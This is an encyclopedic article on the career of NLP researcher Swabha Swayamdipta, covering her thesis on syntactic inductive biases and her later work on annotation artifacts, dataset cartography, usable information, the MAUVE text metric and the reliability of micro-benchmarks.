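# Swabha Swayamdipta: career and research in natural language processing

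## Education, posts, laboratory and awards

Swabha Swayamdipta is a computer scientist at the University of Southern California (USC) in Los Angeles. She studies the quality of the data used to train language models and the reliability of the tests researchers use to evaluate them. She leads the university's Datasets, Interpretability, Language and Learning (DILL) Lab and is an associate director of its Center for AI in Society.

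Her field is natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language. Its main tool today is the language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to give a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). After "the cat sat on the", a good model gives "mat" a high probability and "of" a low one. A chatbot writes by repeating that step. Many tasks also need annotation, the labels that people attach to examples used to train or test models. A label might mark a film review as positive, or a phrase as the name of a company. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items that researchers use to score and compare models.

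For her doctorate, Swayamdipta studied how much grammar a model needs to be given. Since then, she has mostly studied how far annotations and benchmarks should be trusted.

### Studies and posts

Swayamdipta earned her bachelor's degree at the National Institute of Technology in Calicut, India. In a 2023 interview with USC's Viterbi School of Engineering, she said that NLP was not popular at the institute at the time and that she saw little of it. She then earned a master's degree at Columbia University in New York, where Owen Rambow gave her a research assistantship, her first research in the field, and Michael Collins taught her the fundamentals. She thanks both in her doctoral thesis, *Syntactic Inductive Biases for Natural Language Processing* (2019).

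Swayamdipta did her doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh under Noah Smith and Chris Dyer. By the time she finished, Smith was at the University of Washington in Seattle and Dyer was at Google DeepMind. According to an older version of her homepage, she spent most of her PhD as a visiting student at Washington. A University of Illinois profile lists two research internships, one at Google AI in New York in 2017 and one in 2018 at the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), a non-profit research institute in Seattle. The AI2 internship produced the last research chapter of her thesis, which she defended on 8 May 2019.

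In August 2019 she returned to AI2 as a postdoctoral researcher, with the title Young Investigator, and worked there with Yejin Choi until the end of July 2022. She became an assistant professor of computer science at USC on 16 August 2022.

### The thesis: giving a model some grammar

By 2019 neural networks had raised scores across NLP, but they needed a lot of data, and annotated data for tasks about meaning was scarce and mostly in English. People can understand sentences they have never seen because sentences share an underlying structure. Swayamdipta proposed giving models some of that structure in the form of syntax, the rules by which words group into phrases and phrases into larger phrases. An inductive bias is a preference for some solutions over others, and a syntactic inductive bias is a training signal that steers the model towards solutions that follow grammar.

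She tried this mostly on semantic role labelling, the task of working out who did what to whom. In "Bob ate four cakes that he bought", a program has to mark Bob as the eater and the cakes as the thing eaten, then Bob as the buyer and the cakes as the thing bought. The words that fill each role nearly always form a grammatical phrase, so information about where phrases begin and end helps a program find them.

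Her most demanding method, joint parsing, builds the whole grammatical tree and the graph of roles together. The parser moves through the sentence from left to right, with one stack for the unfinished tree and another for the unfinished graph. At each word, it first makes grammatical moves, such as linking the word to an earlier one or setting it aside, and then makes role moves. A neural network chooses each move based on a running summary of both stacks, the remaining words and the moves so far. The parser never revisits a choice, so its running time is proportional to the length of the sentence.

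On data from a 2008 public competition, this parser scored 84.9, against 81.8 for the best earlier joint parsers. The competition's winner, which worked out the grammar first and then the roles using hand-made features, scored 85.5. The role-labelling part of these scores is an F1, a figure out of 100 that combines the share of a program's answers that are right with the share of the right answers that it finds. A comparison on English data from 2009 gives a better measure of what syntax contributed. When Swayamdipta switched the grammar off, the role score fell from 84.97 to 84.39.

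**Syntactic scaffolds.** Whole trees are expensive to compute, and Swayamdipta, Thomson and colleagues (2018), in *Syntactic Scaffolds for Semantic Structures*, asked for much less. A scaffold is a side task that a model practises during training and that its builders then throw away. While the model learns to label roles, it also learns to guess, for every stretch of up to 15 tokens, whether that stretch is a noun or prepositional phrase, some other phrase, or no phrase at all. Training minimises

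total loss = loss on roles + δ × loss on phrases

where a loss is a penalty for wrong answers and δ sets how much the side task counts (1.0 for role labelling). Both tasks draw on the same internal representation of each stretch of text, and that is how the grammar gets into the role labeller. The finished program never runs a parser, so it costs no more to use than one without syntax. Nor do the two kinds of annotation have to cover the same sentences.

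The scaffolded model scored 69.1 on FrameNet, a collection of sentences with fine-grained role labels, where the best earlier system scored 65.5. The team's own model without syntax reached 67.0, so the scaffold accounts for 2.1 of the 3.6 points gained. The scaffold also added 0.8 points on PropBank, which has coarser roles (from 83.0 to 83.8), and 0.6 on coreference resolution, the task of finding which phrases refer to the same person or thing. PropBank is probably the cleanest of these tests because its grammatical labels came from the same sentences as its role labels. For FrameNet, the grammatical labels came from other text, and that extra text may account for some of the gain.

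In another experiment in the thesis, Swayamdipta gave the FrameNet model word representations from ELMo, a language model trained on a large body of plain text. This raised the score without a scaffold from 67.0 to 72.8, and adding the scaffold raised it to 73.5. She took the further gain as a sign that the two improvements were independent, but the scaffold had added 2.1 points without ELMo and only 0.7 with it, which suggests that ELMo already provided much of the same information.

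**Pretraining with shallow syntax.** Chapter 5, the last research chapter, adds grammar to the language model itself. Fully parsing a billion words would have taken too much computation, so Swayamdipta used chunking, a flat approximation of parsing that divides a sentence into short phrases such as "not everyone", "believes" and "the truth". An automatic tagger can mark these chunks with an F1 of about 97. Her modified ELMo predicted each word from the preceding words and the last completed chunk.

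The chunks made almost no difference. Scores were the same with and without them for finding names in news text (91.5), parsing (94.1) and judging the sentiment of film reviews (53.0). On a finer-grained version of the name task, the score rose from 85.7 to 85.9, which is within the variation between training runs. The chunks did carry useful information, since giving them as extra input to a parser without ELMo raised its score from 88.9 to 90.8, but with ELMo the gain was only 0.2.

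Swayamdipta, Peters and colleagues (2019) published this work in August as *Shallow Syntax in Deep Water*, with the same main figures, and reported no significant gain on any of the four tasks. Chapter 5 of the thesis already describes the effect as small. In the thesis abstract, however, Swayamdipta describes the representations from all three methods as effective across a range of tasks, which is hard to reconcile with chapter 5.

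### Hand-made syntax in the age of large models

Later results have mostly agreed with chapter 5. In *Revisiting Semantic Role Labeling*, Youm, Jones and Dorr (2026) adapted three pretrained models to role labelling. The models scored between 86.2 and 87.5 on the CoNLL-2012 data, compared with 83.8 for the scaffolded model. They also gave grammatical links to a large language model, which mainly made its output more stable.

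One reason is that models learn a fair amount of grammar from plain text. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) recovered the grammatical links of a sentence from a model's internal activity far more accurately than from a simple baseline. But their probes were weak on deeply nested structure and tended to link words just because they were close together.

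Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *A Scaled-Up Empirical Study of Syntactic Language Models*. They trained models of up to one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) on text with grammatical tree brackets written into it. Because the brackets give a model extra tokens to compute with, the team added meaningless pause tokens to the text of some ordinary models to make the comparison fairer. At the largest size, the best tree-trained model and the padded one scored about the same on average across 11 tasks. The trees still helped on tests of grammar. At 500 million parameters, the tree-trained model scored 82.8 on BLiMP, a benchmark of grammatical acceptability, while the ordinary model without padding scored 72.3.

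A related idea is to train a model on artificial sequences of nested brackets before training it on real language. Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, found that this saved at least 21 billion tokens of later training for a model with three billion parameters. Earlier researchers had attributed such savings to learned grammatical structure that carries over to natural language, but the paper found no consistent evidence for this. The gains came only from artificial tasks that made the model better at retrieving information from far back in a text.

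Adding syntax by hand can therefore still help where grammatical accuracy is itself the goal, but it looks weak as a general way to build better models. In her thesis, Swayamdipta expected linguistic structure to stay relevant but allowed that models might come to capture it implicitly, and the second prediction has proved more accurate.

In a 2024 paper listed by the DILL Lab, she and Xinyue Cui returned to the subject, using language models to write new sentences that fit a given FrameNet structure. Human judges accepted a high share of the sentences, but adding them to the training data did not improve role labelling. By then, her main research had moved to a problem she raises at the end of her thesis. Crowdsourced datasets contain shallow patterns that give the answer away, and models learn these patterns instead of the reasoning. She wondered whether a model could learn to spot the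 unreliable examples and ignore them.

### The DILL Lab

Swayamdipta set up the lab as soon as she arrived at USC. Dawson (2022), in *Eleven New Faculty Join USC's Department of Computer Science*, lists its first interests as estimating the quality of datasets, collecting useful data semi-automatically, and evaluating how human biases affect datasets and model decisions. The D in the lab's name stood for "Data" then, but stands for "Datasets" on USC Dornsife's profile of her. Her first course, that same August, was on data-centric NLP. She told USC Viterbi that the field had put much of its inventiveness into better models, and that she wanted to treat data and models as a continuum and ask why a given dataset works better for one model than for another.

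Sayan Ghosh and Jaspreet Ranjit were presenting projects for the DILL Lab by November 2022. Ghosh has worked on identifying test items that can distinguish two models, and Ranjit studies how language models and experts can work together on homelessness and suicide intervention. Brihi Joshi joined in January 2023 and splits her doctoral work between the DILL Lab and the INK Lab, Xiang Ren's group at USC. Matthew Finlayson, who publishes with both Ren and Swayamdipta, studies what can be learned about a model from its outputs.

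More recent co-authors include Gregory Yauney, first author of a paper with her at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, and Robin Jia, a USC colleague who shared two papers with her in 2025. Eric Rice, whose background is in social work, has been her main collaborator on homelessness research. The lab works on a wide range of topics for its size. Its 2024 papers also cover summarising video from captions alone and using disagreement among annotators to decide when a model should decline to answer.

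In November 2023 Swayamdipta became an associate director of USC's Center for AI in Society, where she studies how language technology affects social problems. Her homepage, with news up to January 2026, lists her as Gabilan Assistant Professor, a named post at the same rank she was hired at. It also lists her as an Amazon Scholar, a role in which academics work with the company while keeping their university posts.

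### Awards and grants

| Year | Award or grant | What it was for |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | ACL best paper, honourable mention | *Don't Stop Pretraining*, on further training of language models for particular subjects and tasks |
| 2021 | NeurIPS outstanding paper | MAUVE, a measure of the gap between machine-written and human text |
| 2022 | ICML outstanding paper | A way to measure how difficult a dataset is for a given kind of model |
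| 2023 | Intel Rising Star Faculty Award | Her research programme in NLP and machine learning |
| 2023 | AI2 Young Investigators Award | Her research as an early-career scientist |
| 2024 | EMNLP outstanding paper | OATH-Frames, a scheme for classifying attitudes to homelessness on social media |
| 2025 | Apple grant | Sponsored research |
| 2025 | NIH AIM-AHEAD project award, with Eric Rice | AI to help organisations that serve homeless young people |

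ACL and EMNLP are leading conferences in NLP, and NeurIPS and ICML are leading conferences in machine learning. NIH is the US National Institutes of Health. The NeurIPS prize went to six papers out of about 9,000 submissions, and Intel chose 15 researchers worldwide for its 2023 award. Swayamdipta was a co-author on all four prize-winning papers, whose first authors were Suchin Gururangan (2020), Krishna Pillutla (2021), Kawin Ethayarajh (2022) and Ranjit (2024). She won the 2023 AI2 award after leaving the institute for USC, and despite its name, the award is separate from the Young Investigator post she had held there.

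## Finding what is wrong with a dataset

A year before she finished her thesis, Swayamdipta helped show how well a model could perform by relying on shallow patterns in crowdsourced data. She then worked on two ways to find the examples that cause this problem. One tracks how a model learns each example, and the other measures how much usable information each example contains.

### Annotation artifacts

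Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding how one sentence, the hypothesis, relates to another, the premise. If the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" is true, the hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" must also be true, so the pair is an entailment. "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" might be true, so that pair is neutral. "The pets are sitting on a couch" is a contradiction.

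These sentences come from the instructions for SNLI (Stanford NLI), a 2015 dataset of about half a million pairs. Online workers read a photo caption and wrote one hypothesis of each kind. MultiNLI (2018) used the same method with premises from a wider range of writing.

In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), joint first authors Suchin Gururangan and Swayamdipta and their colleagues tested whether the workers had left clues to the label in the sentences they wrote. They trained fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier that uses only the words and word pairs in a text, to predict the label from the hypothesis without the premise. If the hypotheses held no clues, the classifier should do no better than always guessing the most common label, which is right about 35% of the time. It scored 67.0% on SNLI and 53.9% and 52.3% on MultiNLI's two test sets, the second of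 which covers genres missing from the training data. Two other kinds of classifier gave similar results.

An annotation artifact is a pattern of this kind, left by the way people wrote the data, that gives away the label without the intended reasoning. To find the telltale words, the team ranked words by how strongly they went with one label:

- Entailed hypotheses contained general words such as "animal", "instrument" and "outdoors", because workers had replaced a dog with an animal or a beach with the outdoors.
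- Neutral hypotheses contained added details, such as "tall", "sad", "favorite" and "because".
- Contradictions contained "nobody", "no" and "never", and also "sleeping", which rules out almost any activity. "Cat" was on the list too, probably because so many of the photos showed dogs.

Some of these habits may come from the instructions, whose example uses "animals", "outdoors" and a purpose ("to catch a stick"). No single word identifies the label for much of the dataset. "Sleeping" appears in only 3.2% of SNLI's contradictions, and "nobody" in 0.1%. Length was also a clue to the label, as half of all SNLI hypotheses with 12 or more tokens were neutral.

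The team split each test set into an Easy part, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and a Hard part, which it got wrong, and retested three leading NLI systems. The best system scored 86.5% on SNLI overall, but 93.4% on the Easy part and 72.7% on the Hard part. On the first MultiNLI test set, its score fell from 77.0% overall to 64.1% on the Hard part. The team concluded that the field had overestimated its progress. The systems still scored well above chance on the Hard examples, so they must have used the premise to some extent. Wrong labels may also explain part of the gap, because a mislabelled example will often contradict the clues in its wording and so land in the Hard part.

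Deleting the easy examples is a poor remedy. If a researcher removes every contradiction that contains "no", the word becomes a clue for the other two classes. A model can also learn facts from many easy examples, such as that a dog is an animal.

In *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019), a separate team argued that models score misleadingly well on test data that resembles their training data, and tested models across datasets instead. Researchers also disagree about how much artifacts matter. In *WANLI* (2022), a paper on building a better NLI dataset, Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues acknowledge work by Srikanth and Rudinger and by Eisenstein that questions whether such patterns make models less robust. It takes a further experiment, like the Easy and Hard split, to show that a model actually uses a shortcut that the data makes possible.

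Hypotheses written by language models also contain giveaway words, as *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) shows. When trained on SNLI's hypotheses alone, BERT, a language model from 2018, scored 72% on SNLI and 88% on the data written by GPT-4. GPT-4's hypotheses apparently follow the same patterns as the crowd workers', and more consistently.

Researchers are still working on remedies. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) reports that every hypothesis containing the words "nobody is" in the data it analysed was a contradiction, and proposes having a language model write counterexamples. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) trains a hypothesis-only model and combines its predictions with those of the main model during training, so that the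 main model gains little by learning the same clues.

The hypothesis-only test has also become a check on new datasets. *SEA-NLI* (2026), which covers Southeast Asian culture, applied it to two models with 27 billion parameters. Their F1 scores were between 77 and 88 with both sentences, and between 21 and 29 with the hypothesis alone, below the 33.3 expected from random guessing. The low scores are encouraging but do not rule out artifacts, because a model that answers "neutral" to nearly everything when the premise is missing would also score below 33.3.

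### Dataset cartography

The hypothesis-only test divides examples into two crude groups, and it only works where a task has a part that one can hide. Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, wanted a more general way to tell which examples in a large dataset are useful and which are suspect. Swayamdipta led this work at AI2. Her idea was to watch the model while it trains. Training usually takes several epochs, or passes through the data, and after each one it is easy to record the probability that the model gives to an example's correct label. Over E epochs, with p₁ to p_E as those probabilities, two numbers summarise the record:

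confidence: μ = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_E) / E

variability: σ = √( [(p₁ − μ)² + (p₂ − μ)² + … + (p_E − μ)²] / E )

Confidence is the mean probability of the correct label and variability is its standard deviation. "Correct" here means the label in the dataset, which may itself be wrong. Three invented examples over five epochs show the main patterns:

| Probability of the correct label after each epoch | Confidence | Variability | Type |
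|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.95, 0.97, 0.98, 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.03 | Easy to learn |
| 0.20, 0.70, 0.30, 0.80, 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.23 | Ambiguous |
| 0.05, 0.10, 0.05, 0.08, 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.02 | Hard to learn |

Plotting every example by these two numbers gives a data map. The team drew maps for four datasets using RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. Besides SNLI and MultiNLI, they used WinoGrande, a test of common sense in which a program chooses which of two words fits a gap, and QNLI, in which it decides whether a sentence answers a question. In all four, most examples were easy to learn. An example's type depends on the model and can change when a different one is used.

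The team then trained new copies of RoBERTa on only part of the map, a third of each dataset. They tested each copy on familiar data, held back from the same dataset, and on unfamiliar data that other researchers had collected separately or designed to mislead models. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Dataset and test | All the data | Random third | Hard-to-learn third | Ambiguous third |
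|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande, familiar | 79.7 | 73.3 | 77.9 | 78.7 |
| WinoGrande, unfamiliar | 86.0 | 85.6 | 87.2 | 87.6 |
| SNLI, familiar | 92.0 | 91.3 | 91.8 | 92.2 |
| SNLI, unfamiliar | 61.8 | 60.4 | 62.0 | 63.5 |
| MultiNLI, familiar | 90.2 | 89.8 | 89.5 | 90.1 |
| MultiNLI, unfamiliar | 65.0 | 64.6 | 65.3 | 66.9 |
| QNLI, familiar | 93.7 | 92.7 | 93.3 | 93.8 |
| QNLI, unfamiliar | 81.7 | 78.3 | 83.3 | 83.9 |

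On unfamiliar data, models trained on the ambiguous third scored higher than models trained on the full dataset in all four cases, by between 1.6 and 2.2 points. On familiar data, they scored at most about a point lower, and sometimes slightly higher. The gains are modest, and the SNLI and MultiNLI figures are the best of three runs. Liu and colleagues suggest that ambiguous examples contain fewer artifacts, the misleading patterns in a dataset, and that many may be counterexamples to those patterns, which a model takes longer to learn.

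Ambiguous examples alone are not enough to train a model. When the team trained RoBERTa on only the most ambiguous 17% of WinoGrande or less, it scored at chance, although random samples of the same size worked. Replacing a tenth of that 17% with easy examples allowed the model to learn again. Some earlier work, including a filtering method Swayamdipta had helped develop, AFLite, recommended discarding easy examples, and this result complicates that advice.

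Cartography also saves less computation than the table suggests. To find the best third, one first has to train a model on everything.

The team suspected that many hard-to-learn examples had the wrong label. To check, they flipped the labels of 1% of WinoGrande's training examples, all from the easy region, and retrained RoBERTa. The flipped examples moved towards low confidence. The team then built a simple classifier that recognises flipped examples from confidence alone, and ran it on the original data. It flagged 31 of about 40,000 WinoGrande examples and about 15,000 of SNLI's 500,000.

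Two authors relabelled samples without seeing the original labels. They judged 76% of the flagged SNLI examples to be mislabelled or ambiguous, against 4% of the others. In WinoGrande the shares were 67% and 13%, though the first figure is based on only 31 flagged examples. Flagged examples make up only about 3% of SNLI, so most of the hard-to-learn third is probably labelled correctly, which may explain why training on that third also worked fairly well. Removing the flagged examples from WinoGrande made little difference to the trained model.

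Klie, Webber and Gurevych (2022), in *Annotation Error Detection*, cite the paper as one that treats error detection as a side topic and does not evaluate it thoroughly. That seems fair, because the paper's check covered two datasets and its authors did the relabelling themselves. Klie and colleagues rebuilt 18 methods, including data-map confidence, and compared them on common datasets. They could apply data-map confidence only to classifying whole texts, not to labelling words or phrases within them.

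**Cartography for larger models.** Later researchers have applied the method to other problems. *Harnessing Dataset Cartography for Improved Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2023) uses it to help models combine familiar parts in new ways. The most relevant recent test is *Hidden Cartographer* (Qin, Qin and colleagues, 2026), which adapts the method to language models with seven billion parameters that write whole answers instead of picking a label. It replaces the probability of the correct label with the probability of the reference answer, averaged over its tokens so that long answers are not at a disadvantage.

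They also address a problem with the original method, which needs labels to identify the examples worth labelling. Their system starts with a small labelled sample and trains a second, small model to predict confidence and variability from the language model's internal activity as it processes a question. Experts then answer the most promising questions, and the system computes the actual confidence and variability for those and keeps about the best half for training.

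On medical questions, experts labelled 30% of the data and the model trained on 15%. It scored 51.5% on average, compared with 48.6% for a random 15% and 53.1% for all the data. Most of the gain over the random sample came from cartography. When the team chose the first 30% at random and used the data map only to cut it to 15%, the model still scored 51.0%. In law and finance, the selected data beat the full dataset by 10 and 19 points, but even a random sample beat the full dataset. That suggests something was wrong with the full data or the way the model trained on it, so the medical result is the better guide.

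Qin and colleagues use a score that rewards both high confidence and high variability but penalises extreme values of both, so they too do not simply pick the most ambiguous examples. The basic measurements from 2020 have therefore remained useful on somewhat larger models, but researchers now use them differently. The main results are for Llama 2, a 2023 model, and nobody in this line of work has yet shown the same benefit on a model near the current frontier.

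### WaNLI: writing new examples from the map

A data map can also guide the writing of new data. A team led by Alisa Liu at the University of Washington took the most ambiguous quarter of MultiNLI and grouped each example with four others that seemed to need similar reasoning. They gave each group to GPT-3, which wrote five new examples in the same pattern. The team kept the half on which a trained model's predictions had varied most between epochs, and crowd workers then labelled, fixed or discarded each one. The resulting dataset, WaNLI, has 107,885 examples.

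RoBERTa did better on all eight outside test sets after training on WaNLI than after training on MultiNLI, which is about four times as large. Its score rose from 78.1% to 89.3% on HANS, which tests whether models rely on word overlap, and from 32.4% to 41.1% on Adversarial NLI, a set of examples that people wrote so that existing models would get them wrong. A hypothesis-only classifier scored 41.6% on WaNLI and 49.6% on an equally large subset of MultiNLI, so WaNLI has weaker artifacts. It still has some of its own, including odd ones such as the words "second" and "was". The team could not afford to rebuild the dataset with individual steps left out, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from cartography and how much from GPT-3 or the human review.

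### Usable information

Data maps of SNLI and a grammar dataset may look different, but the difference doesn't show which dataset is harder. In *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021) aimed to measure the difficulty of datasets and single examples on one scale. Kawin Ethayarajh of Stanford University led the work during an internship at AI2, with Swayamdipta as last author, and the paper won its ICML award in 2022.

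The theory comes from *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020). In standard information theory, encrypting a film review does not change how much information it holds about whether the reviewer liked the film, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. But an ordinary classifier cannot use the encrypted review. Xu and colleagues therefore measure only the information that can be used by a given family of models, which they call V. For example, V might be every version of BERT that training could produce.

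Ethayarajh and colleagues extended this to single examples with pointwise V-information (PVI):

PVI = log₂ p(label, given the input) − log₂ p(label, given a blank input)

Computing PVI requires fine-tuning (further training) two copies of a model, one on the normal data and the other on the same labels with every input left blank. The second copy can only learn how common each label is. PVI measures, in bits, how much seeing the input raises the probability of the correct label, with one bit meaning that the probability doubles. If the probability rises from 1/3 to 0.9, PVI is +1.43 bits. If it falls from 1/3 to 0.1, PVI is −1.74 bits. The average PVI over held-out examples measures the usable information in the dataset, and a low average means the dataset is hard for that model.

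By this measure, SNLI was easier for BERT than MultiNLI, although both test the same task. CoLA, in which a model judges whether sentences are grammatical, looked harder than either, but some of that difference may come from its having fewer labels. An input can provide at most 1.58 bits on average with three equally common labels, as in SNLI and MultiNLI, and at most 1 bit with CoLA's two.

Comparing versions of the same input gives clearer results. For SNLI's contradictions, BERT got an average of 1.31 bits from the full input, 1.22 bits when the words were in random order, 0.59 bits from the hypothesis alone, and essentially nothing from the premise alone. The other two labels followed the same pattern. Word order therefore hardly matters in a dataset meant to test reasoning about sentences, and the hypothesis alone provides roughly half of the usable information. This agrees with the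 2018 result and measures the size of the effect. In a hate-speech dataset, just 50 potentially offensive words provided 0.49 of the 0.72 bits available.

PVI can also identify wrong labels. One of the lowest values in SNLI's test set, −7.9 bits, belonged to a pair labeled "entailment" even though the premise describes a woman laughing and the hypothesis denies it. Across SNLI, MultiNLI and CoLA, models began to get examples wrong at a PVI of about 0.5 bits. Different models largely agreed on which SNLI examples were hard, with correlations above 0.80, but on CoLA the correlations were only between 0.40 and 0.65. Single PVI values are therefore less trustworthy on a dataset with little usable information.

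The method also assumes that the dataset is large enough and that the fine-tuned model is close to the best in its family. Overtraining quickly breaks the second assumption. After ten epochs on SNLI, the estimates were at their lowest, though accuracy had barely dropped.

Recent work on large language models has mostly used the measure without testing it. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) uses the framework mainly for its common scale in bits. *Empowering Large Language Models in Wireless Communication* (2025) uses PVI in fine-tuning models for that field, and *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) uses the underlying theory to compare the internal representations of different models.

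*Exploiting Contextual Knowledge in LLMs through V-usable Information based Layer Enhancement* (2025) measures usable information in each layer of Llama models and generally finds more of it in the middle layers than in the last one. Information that a model holds partway through its computation can therefore be harder to use by the time the model produces an answer.

The harder problem is that chatbots write free text. Ethayarajh and colleagues defined PVI for a fixed set of labels and left open-ended text to future work. Computing PVI also requires fine-tuning two copies of the model, which takes a lot of compute for a large model, and outsiders often can't do it when the developer keeps the model private.

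### Don't Stop Pretraining

The choice of unlabelled text matters too. In *Don't Stop Pretraining*, Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues (2020), including Swayamdipta, examined whether a model already trained on a wide range of text benefits from more training on text about a particular subject. They gave RoBERTa a second round of pretraining on biomedical papers, computer science papers, news or product reviews, and tested it on two tasks in each area. Scores rose on seven of the eight tasks and stayed the same on one. The largest gain was in identifying why one computer science paper cites another, where F1 rose from 63.0 to 75.4, although that test has only 139 examples. Extra pretraining on text from the wrong subject usually made the model worse than no extra pretraining.

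Continuing pretraining on only the task's own training texts, without their labels, took less computation. This improved results on all eight tasks, and on one biomedical task it was nearly 60 times faster than pretraining on texts from the whole subject. Combining the two methods worked best on nearly every task. However, a model adapted only to one task's texts did worse on the other task in the same subject.

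## Testing language models and tracing their outputs

Writing a story or an email has no single correct answer, so testing models on such tasks requires different methods from testing them on labelled data. Swayamdipta has worked on several of these methods, on how far people can trust benchmarks, and on how to tell which model produced an output.

### Scoring free text

In *MAUVE*, Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) proposed evaluating open-ended machine writing by comparing a large collection of it with a large collection of human text. An older method scores a machine translation by counting the words it shares with a person's translation. This doesn't work for open-ended writing, because two good continuations of the same story may share almost no words.

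A program can go wrong in two ways. It may write things that people hardly ever write, such as the same sentence over and over, or it may play safe and miss much of what people do write. MAUVE combines both errors in one score:

1. A language model (GPT-2 Large) turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar passages.
2. A standard algorithm sorts all the passages, human and machine together, into 500 clusters. P is the share of human passages in each cluster, and Q is the share of machine passages.
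3. A curve shows the trade-off between the two errors. To draw it, the program mixes the two sets of shares, R = λP + (1 − λ)Q, and measures how far each set is from the mixture.
4. The score is the area under the curve. It is 1 if the two collections match and close to 0 if they have little in common.

The distance in step 3 is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(P, R) = Σ P log(P/R), summed over the clusters. Comparing P with Q directly could give an infinite result, because some clusters may contain only human text. Each value of λ between 0 and 1 gives one point on the curve:

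( exp(−5 × KL(Q, R)), exp(−5 × KL(P, R)) )

The first number falls when the machine produces text that people don't write, and the second falls when it fails to produce text that people write. Suppose there are two clusters, with human text split 50/50 between them and machine text split 90/10. An equal mixture of the two is split 70/30, the divergences are 0.12 and 0.09, and the resulting point is (0.56, 0.65).

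The way a program picks tokens affects the score as much as the model does. When GPT-2 XL always took the most probable token, it repeated itself and scored 0.02. Drawing tokens at random according to their probabilities scored 0.88, and discarding the least probable tokens first raised the score to 0.94. A common measure based on the text's predictability rated the repetitive text above text from ordinary random sampling.

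Pillutla and colleagues also asked 214 crowd workers to compare continuations written by people and by eight versions of GPT-2. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, MAUVE's agreement with the workers was 0.95 for how human the text seemed, 0.86 for how sensible it was and 0.81 for how interesting it was. The best of the other measures reached 0.83, 0.74 and 0.64. These results are strong, but they come from only eight systems, all in one model family.

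Pimentel, Meister and Cotterell (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation*, accepted that MAUVE works but argued that it was "right for the wrong reasons". MAUVE's creators had attributed its success to the new curve. Pimentel and colleagues kept the clusters but replaced the curve with older measures of divergence. These matched human judgments about as well as MAUVE did, and two of them did slightly better. Every measure tested did worse without the clusters.

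They also found that removing every "a", "an" and "the" from human articles barely changed the MAUVE score, and the damaged articles still scored better than GPT-2 XL's normal output. A developer could therefore raise the score without improving the text. The experiments in *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (2022), a longer study of the measure, also suggest that the embedding matters, since many kinds worked but simple counts of word sequences did poorly.

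Researchers now often ask people to choose between two models' answers, but some prompts don't reveal a difference between the models. In *Compare without Despair*, Ghosh, Srinivasan and Swayamdipta (2024) showed raters five pairs of summaries for each of 100 news articles, and the raters picked the same model only 46% of the time. The paper proposes a measure called separability, which uses several answers from each model to the same prompt and subtracts the similarity between the two models' answers from the similarity among the more consistent model's answers. When separability was below about 0.2, most raters switched between models depending on which pair they saw, so a single preference was mostly noise. Raters' choices became steadier as separability rose. The human tests covered only summaries, and high separability doesn't show which model is better.

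### How far to trust a small benchmark

Running a model on every question in a large benchmark is slow and expensive, so several groups have proposed micro-benchmarks, small subsets that stand in for the whole, some with as few as 10 questions. In *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025), Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta tested whether these subsets rank models in the same order as the full benchmark. They presented the work at ICLR 2026.

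Earlier checks relied on averages, such as how well the overall ranking of many models matched the full one. But almost any test can tell a strong model from a weak one, so a good average can hide failures on close pairs. The team instead grouped pairs of models by the gap between their scores on the full benchmark, in steps of half a percentage point. For each group, they worked out how often the small test put the better model first. They call their measure the minimum detectable ability difference (MDAD):

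MDAD = the smallest gap at which the small test ranks at least 80% of pairs correctly

Guessing would get 50% right. The 80% threshold is a convention from statistics, and other thresholds gave similar results.

The team used published results for 470 models (366 for MMLU) on four benchmarks. MMLU and MMLU-Pro contain exam-style questions on many subjects, BIG-Bench Hard contains varied reasoning tasks, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions. The team compared two kinds of random sampling with four methods that choose questions based on how other models answered them. One of these, Anchor Points, groups questions together if models' confidence on them rises and falls together, then takes one question from each group.

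| Benchmark | Questions in full | MDAD of the best method with 10 questions | Size at which random sampling does about as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 10,631 | 3 points | 250 |
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | 3.5 points | 250 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 5,761 | 6 points | 250 |
| GPQA | 448 | 6.5 points | 200 |

Most methods did far worse than the best one. With 10 MMLU questions, random sampling needed a gap of 20 points, and a method called tinyBenchmarks needed 12.5. At the sizes in the last column, every method had an MDAD of 2 points or less. When two models were 2 points apart on MMLU-Pro, no method ranked them correctly more than 65% of the time with 10 questions, but with 500, even random sampling did so more than 90% of the time.

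Anchor Points, which groups a benchmark's questions and picks one from each group, was the best method for the smallest subsets but the worst for subsets of 1,000 questions. At that size on MMLU-Pro, nearly half of the groups contained a single question, while the largest tenth held half the benchmark. The authors suspect that this imbalance caused the poor result, since one question had to represent each large group.

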